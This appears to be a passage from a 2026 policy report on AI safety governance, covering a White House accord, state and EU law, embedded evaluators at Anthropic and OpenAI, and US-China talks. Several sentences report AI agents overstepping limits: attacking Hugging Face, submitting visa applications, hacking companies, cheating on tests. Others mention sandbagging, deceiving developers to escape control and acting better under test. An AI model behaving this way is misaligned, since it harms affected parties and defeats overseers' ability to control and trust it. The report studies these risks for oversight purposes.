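The Accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats as areas to monitor, but sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The December statement says the controls must cover "critical areas", but IT之家 points out that nobody has fully defined them. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" is comparing them with the company's own intentions, so a company that intends to review one in every thousand actions by its AI agents would pass if it did so.

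The December dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies promised only to aim for the board meeting. Outsiders will also find it much harder to learn what the auditor found than to check that one was hired, because the reports go to the board committee and nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in who checks the auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments.

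The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Zuckerberg called the document a start.

A company that lies about its compliance could still get into legal trouble, because American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers and listed companies from misleading investors. A signatory that says nothing about its compliance would be harder to sue. The FTC normally handles consumer deception, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, so the government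 could still involve the agency.

The task force may yet recommend something stronger. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, a deadline that would fall in mid-February 2027 if counted from that date. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. It had already taken its first formal action in response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

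### Government testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a release. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

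OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws and could repair them cheaply. But if acting on a finding would cost a company months of sales, a voluntary agreement gives the government no way to require it.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 took the same approach, providing for a government review of frontier models before release but letting companies choose whether to take part. Axios reported that Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory. That same month, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Companies can therefore decline the review and still face an intervention they may be unable to predict. A statute with published criteria could be stricter than the order and still give them more certainty.

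Compulsory testing can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. If five companies each released a model every quarter and CAISI could finish one evaluation a month, eight of the 20 models released each year would go out without a completed test. The institute also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. It thinks government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

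### How companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

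A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but published nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores measure what outsiders could confirm, so they are better evidence that the commitments were hard to check than that companies broke them. An agreement could address this by having an auditor examine the security in confidence and publish only a verdict.

The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were better designed in that they had a deadline. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explaining how they would stay below them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, by METR's count, though some were late.

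*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The criteria demand more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score is not a breach, but it does show how little a company had to do to keep its promise. Under the AI Seoul Summit (2024) text, companies should be "appropriately transparent" with outsiders, and each company can decide what is appropriate.

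Vague wording also makes it hard to settle whether a company has broken a promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the model experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. A promise to publish "before anyone outside the company can use the model" would have left much less room for dispute.

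### Binding rules in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

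A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply to everyone, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code resembles a pledge, but the Commission can punish a signatory that breaches the underlying law.

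In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents.

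China's binding rules cover services offered to the public and have no compute threshold. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Official technical standards require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. China therefore requires a check before release, which American federal law does not. But the check mainly covers political and other prohibited content, and the measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. A national safety framework discusses loss of control, but only as guidance.

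| Rules | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | Under the code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
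| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Chinese rules | Public services, whatever the size of the model | Four hours for major cybersecurity incidents, one hour for operators of critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law, and possible suspension of the service |

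California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in roughly every ten minutes, so it would hardly affect a decision about when to release a model. The same company's maximum fine in the EU would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost a leading company more than the fine. In California, bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits may matter more than the official penalty.

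SB 53 requires companies to keep promises that they write themselves. This makes frameworks like those promised in Seoul legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises few and vague, so that they are harder to violate. Companies may also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

A dispute in February 2026 showed the difficulty of turning company pledges into enforceable law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.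 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

How a law defines an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody might fall outside both clauses, even though other developers could learn most from such near misses.

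The EU AI Act requires the makers of certain AI models to report serious incidents, but it defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the finished products built on those models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reading the definition literally could defeat the purpose of the duty, and that regulators should follow the broader approach in the EU's code of practice. No court has ruled on the question yet.

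Official enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the New York law is not yet in force. Private plaintiffs have moved faster. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought a class action in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs also invoke SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. If a court agrees, SB 53, a transparency law, could increase companies' liability for what their models do.

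### Amodei's five principles

Existing American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation that would also let the government stop the companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles in detail.

| Principle | Proposed rule | What a statute would still have to settle |
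|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | What counts as a serious incident, and how soon companies must report it |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block release, training or internal use | How much risk is unacceptable, and how a company can appeal |
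| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access an employee would have to safety practices and risk controls | Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what they may publish |
| Limit on self-improvement | A waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors | How to measure "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | The unit of measurement and the limit itself |

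The first three principles build on things companies or regulators already do, so a legislature could write them into law fairly quickly. The pacing principle is much less developed. It has no number, date or method of measurement, and would fail the first of the five questions if Congress enacted it as written. A bill could impose assessments and tests immediately and instruct an agency to develop the measurements needed to limit pace.

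The power to block internal use is the largest change from present law. SB 53 requires companies to tell California about the risks of models they use internally, but does not let the state block that use. An administration could abuse this power by holding up a model because it dislikes the company's politics, or by approving one as a favour. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and quick court appeals would help, although judges may struggle to review evidence that is both technical and classified.

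His main argument for legislation is that voluntary restraint fails if even one company refuses to join. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote. Other companies have moved in the same direction. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to show that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks for compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released, and for a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft has not signed the Accord, but these proposals go further than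 the Accord does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called the November proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. In September he had made the broader accusation that the alarm about AI was a political ploy by the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "regulatory capture" is too weak a term because big companies don't need to capture rules they originated.

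The economic argument behind the charge is sound. If a required audit costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 5% for one with sales of $100 million. A leading company could also help write tests around methods it already uses, leaving only its rivals to catch up.

Thresholds can remove much of the advantage that regulation gives large companies over small ones. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has a product to sell. A compute threshold covers that start-up and still exempts the great majority of AI businesses, since few can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

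Of the five principles, the charge best fits embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already admits them and a law requiring them would impose new costs mainly on its competitors. Legislators can ask who would pay for each rule, let an agency choose the tests without giving companies a veto, and publish every draft a company submits, all without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Refusing to regulate would also leave the conflict of interest in place, because under the Accord the companies set their own standards and hire their own auditors.

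### Federal and state law

Congress has considered several bills that would make safety checks compulsory. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and prevent states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic leadership rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

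A Senate draft in September would go further by creating a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, including one that required incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late September, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made an earlier set of House proposals obsolete.

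Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Trump opposes regulation, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Stanton quotes one public policy professor who expects vetoes and another who thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on safety.

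Both drafts ran into the dispute over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Companies say a single national standard would spare them from following up to 50 sets of rules for the same model. Many in Congress accept this in principle but are wary of overriding state laws without imposing strong federal duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national legislative framework, which Congress has not enacted.

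In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of the three state laws on frontier models described recent incidents as a warning, citing agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. States have been able to act while the federal government has not, and California's SB 27 would go beyond transparency to limit development itself. A three-year freeze on state laws about AI development would probably stop that bill.

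Amodei supports preemption if it is "surgical". Federal law would displace state rules only on the safety matters it covers, and states could still regulate subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. This would avoid contradictory tests for the same model, but its value depends on the federal rules being at least as strong as those they replace. Congress could write that condition into the statute by keeping state law in force until the federal agency had its staff, budget and first tests in place, and by restoring state law if the agency stopped carrying out the tests. Companies would then have a reason to support an effective regulator, because they would have a single standard only while it was doing its job.

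## Checking compliance inside AI companies

Governments can look for chips and data centres from outside, but most of the evidence about whether a company keeps its safety promises is inside the company. The evidence an outsider must see depends on the promise being checked.

| Subject | Example of a promise | What an outsider must see |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models | Test for dangerous abilities before release | The model with and without its safeguards, and the software that lets it act as an agent |
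| Training runs | Delay pretraining until January | Start dates, compute records, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) |
| Internal use | Keep a new model out of AI research for 14 days | Logs of which people and AI agents used the model, and for what |
| Security | Protect model weights from theft | Access records and the results of trial break-ins |
| Decisions | Hold back a model that fails its tests | Risk reports, records of who approved what, and interviews with staff |

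A tester who has only the finished model could not tell whether Anthropic had kept its 14-day waiting period. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues more broadly in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on how well the company monitors its models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo says tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in its conclusion because it wants to do embedded work.

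Access can also reveal differences between what a company believes and what it publishes. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

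Evaluators can't read every internal session, so it matters who chooses the ones they read. If a fraction r of sessions break a rule, an evaluator who reads n random sessions has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of finding at least one violation. When one session in 1,000 breaks the rule, reading 300 gives a 26% chance and reading 3,000 gives 95%. These figures assume random selection, so they don't apply if the company picks the sessions.

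Some promises are hard to check even with full access. Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Today, an evaluator can confirm a start date but can only give an opinion on whether a model is safe. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can examine the reasoning.

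### Four arrangements

| | Tests before release | Periodic audit | Embedded evaluators | Government inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A nearly finished model, sometimes with its written reasoning | Mostly documents that the company supplies | Internal records, tools, training runs and staff, within agreed limits | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Independence | The company usually picks the testers | The company usually picks the auditor | The company can end the arrangement | Strong against the company, weaker against politicians |
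| Who pays | The company, donors or a government | Usually the company | Donors or the company, which often supplies free computing | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies |
| Right to publish | Usually after the company reviews a draft | Depends on the contract | Yes, with redactions and sometimes delays | Depends on the law, which may require secrecy |
| What it misses | Most of training, internal use and decisions | Events between audits, and whatever the company leaves out | Anything outside the agreed scope | Problems that inspectors lack the skill or staff to recognise |

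Testing before release is the most established of these checks. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. In some cases it has also shared the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such access helps testers notice sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The marketing agency Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI pays testers with money or subsidised computing, whatever their results, and reviews their drafts for confidential information. Even a good test of a model may miss what it can do as an agent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

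Periodic audits cover more but can arrive late. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR later published an updated review that took into account changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Accord's signatories must hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and they will face the same problem if audits are annual and new models appear every few months.

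No country yet stations inspectors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Industry fees cover most of the commission's budget, but the operators don't choose the inspectors, who must move to another site after several years. An AI inspectorate could use the same arrangements, though it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

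### METR at Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and the training processes that produce them. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first long assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

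On 15 October the company announced wider access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Six METR employees get desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether something belongs in a category.

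Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment. The terms let it remove any non-public information, and the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

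METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. Readers have less information than METR had for judging which is right.

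Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would work against pacing. But a company could use the same reason to withhold almost any embarrassing fact about the speed of research. Giving the complete report to a government agency would protect the secrets without leaving the company as the only judge of what needs to be secret.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

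METR deserves credit for publishing what it found, but its November conclusion supported Amodei's argument that AI research was speeding up. The arrangement would be much better tested if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise.

Anthropic also uses other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This would ease the staff shortage, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

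One solution is to charge all frontier companies a levy and have a public body choose who evaluates whom. A team of 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with four organisations.

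| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two have provisionally agreed on a second study, of monitoring |
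| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research for redactions and delays before publication. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

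Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

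Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a major restriction because access to such models is one of the main reasons to have embedded evaluators. The committee will see those results, so its independence matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety decisions. The attorneys general could therefore reasonably ask what the committee did with Transluce's findings.

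Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

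Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised and that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Even limited access can be useful. An earlier outside test found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company then extended its coverage.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station at large banks. Evaluators and examiners do similar daily work but have very different powers. A bank can't refuse examiners its records or send them away. When examiners find a problem, they can require the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, their agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it, remove executives or restrict its business. In 2018, after scandals at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank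 from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until 2025. A regulator would have a comparable power if it could stop an AI company from training larger models until the company fixed its safety practices.

METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are generally confidential. Publicity is the main pressure an embedded evaluator can apply, so redactions weaken the evaluator more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

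Supervision has failed even with these powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses or acted forcefully enough on those they had identified. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for resolving each serious finding and specifying a restriction that would apply automatically if the company missed it.

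AI evaluators who see one training run or a few chosen models could miss a problem elsewhere, as bank examiners did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Dozens of examiners worked on site while traders in one unit lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information about the trades and that its regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs in the reports it did receive.

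In another failure, the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, some of which could choose their regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to its supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the agency's fees, collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI company that can replace a strict evaluator with a more agreeable one puts its evaluators under similar pressure.

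### Protecting staff who report problems

A small team of evaluators depends on employees to tell it where to look. Whether they can do so safely depends partly on the law. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that California law generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. SB 53 adds protection for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

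Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to control such details, which could help a thief or a competitor. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to speak up but also lists breaches of security policy as misconduct.

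In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the company's account and say they never believed they were acting outside their jobs. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, while OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says senior people knew of the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

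The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Congressman Greg Casar said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the case as a warning about self-policing. Bullock reserved judgement on the dismissals, but knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The researchers asked for written rules on working with such organisations. Those rules would help whichever account is correct, because employees who can't tell what is allowed will probably say less.

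A narrower protection could cover only disclosures to evaluators whom the company has already admitted and who are bound by confidentiality. In Apollo's pilot, by contrast, NPR reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule protects secrets, but it would deter anyone who feared retaliation.

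### Signs that a check has become a formality

Evaluators can publish regular reports without affecting what a company does. A company or its evaluators could report several of the signs as numbers.

| Sign | What to publish |
|---|---|
| The company keeps refusing access | Requests made, granted and refused |
| Redactions cover the main evidence | How many conclusions depend on redacted material |
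| Reports arrive after the decisions they concern | Days between each report and the release or internal use of the model |
| Problems stay open | Serious findings unresolved after 90 days |
| The company shops for lenient evaluators | Contracts ended or not renewed, with both sides' reasons |
| Employees stay away | Conversations held without the company's prior approval |
| Nothing changes | Releases, training runs or safeguards that the company changed because of a finding |

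None of these numbers is conclusive alone. A careful company may give its evaluators little to complain about, and a company can delay a trivial release to appear responsive. Planting a known fault, such as a simulated breach of a waiting period, would give clearer evidence. If evaluators can't find it with their normal access, they would probably miss a real one too.

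## Negotiating between the United States and China

Evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI learn nothing about what DeepSeek is training in Hangzhou, and Congress has no power over the company. The American lead is usually measured in months, so a slowdown longer than that lead would need China's agreement. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither had publicly agreed to slow its own AI development.

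### What each government wants

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats AI as a race that the United States must win. Under the plan, agencies should keep advanced chips from adversaries, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and help American companies export AI to allies. The plan also warns that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a national lead does not remove those dangers.

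The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 is based on the principle that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain, and calls for AI to always remain under human control. Xi Jinping used almost the same words about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

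| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | To keep its lead and sell American AI abroad | To catch up, buy or build advanced chips, and help write the rules |
| Fears | Cyberattacks with Chinese models, theft of American AI, weapons in terrorists' hands | Containment by a closed American bloc, and AI that escapes control |
| Rejects | Global governance of AI | Rules set by a small group of countries |

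The United States and China also disagree about where to negotiate. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to have a central role and has proposed a world AI organisation. But its Foreign Ministry also called talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). A two-country channel is therefore acceptable to both, but the United States would oppose negotiating a treaty at the UN.

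### The talks so far

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had held one meeting on AI, in Geneva that May, and did not hold another before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

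Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a dialogue and an incident channel. Stan quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
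| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
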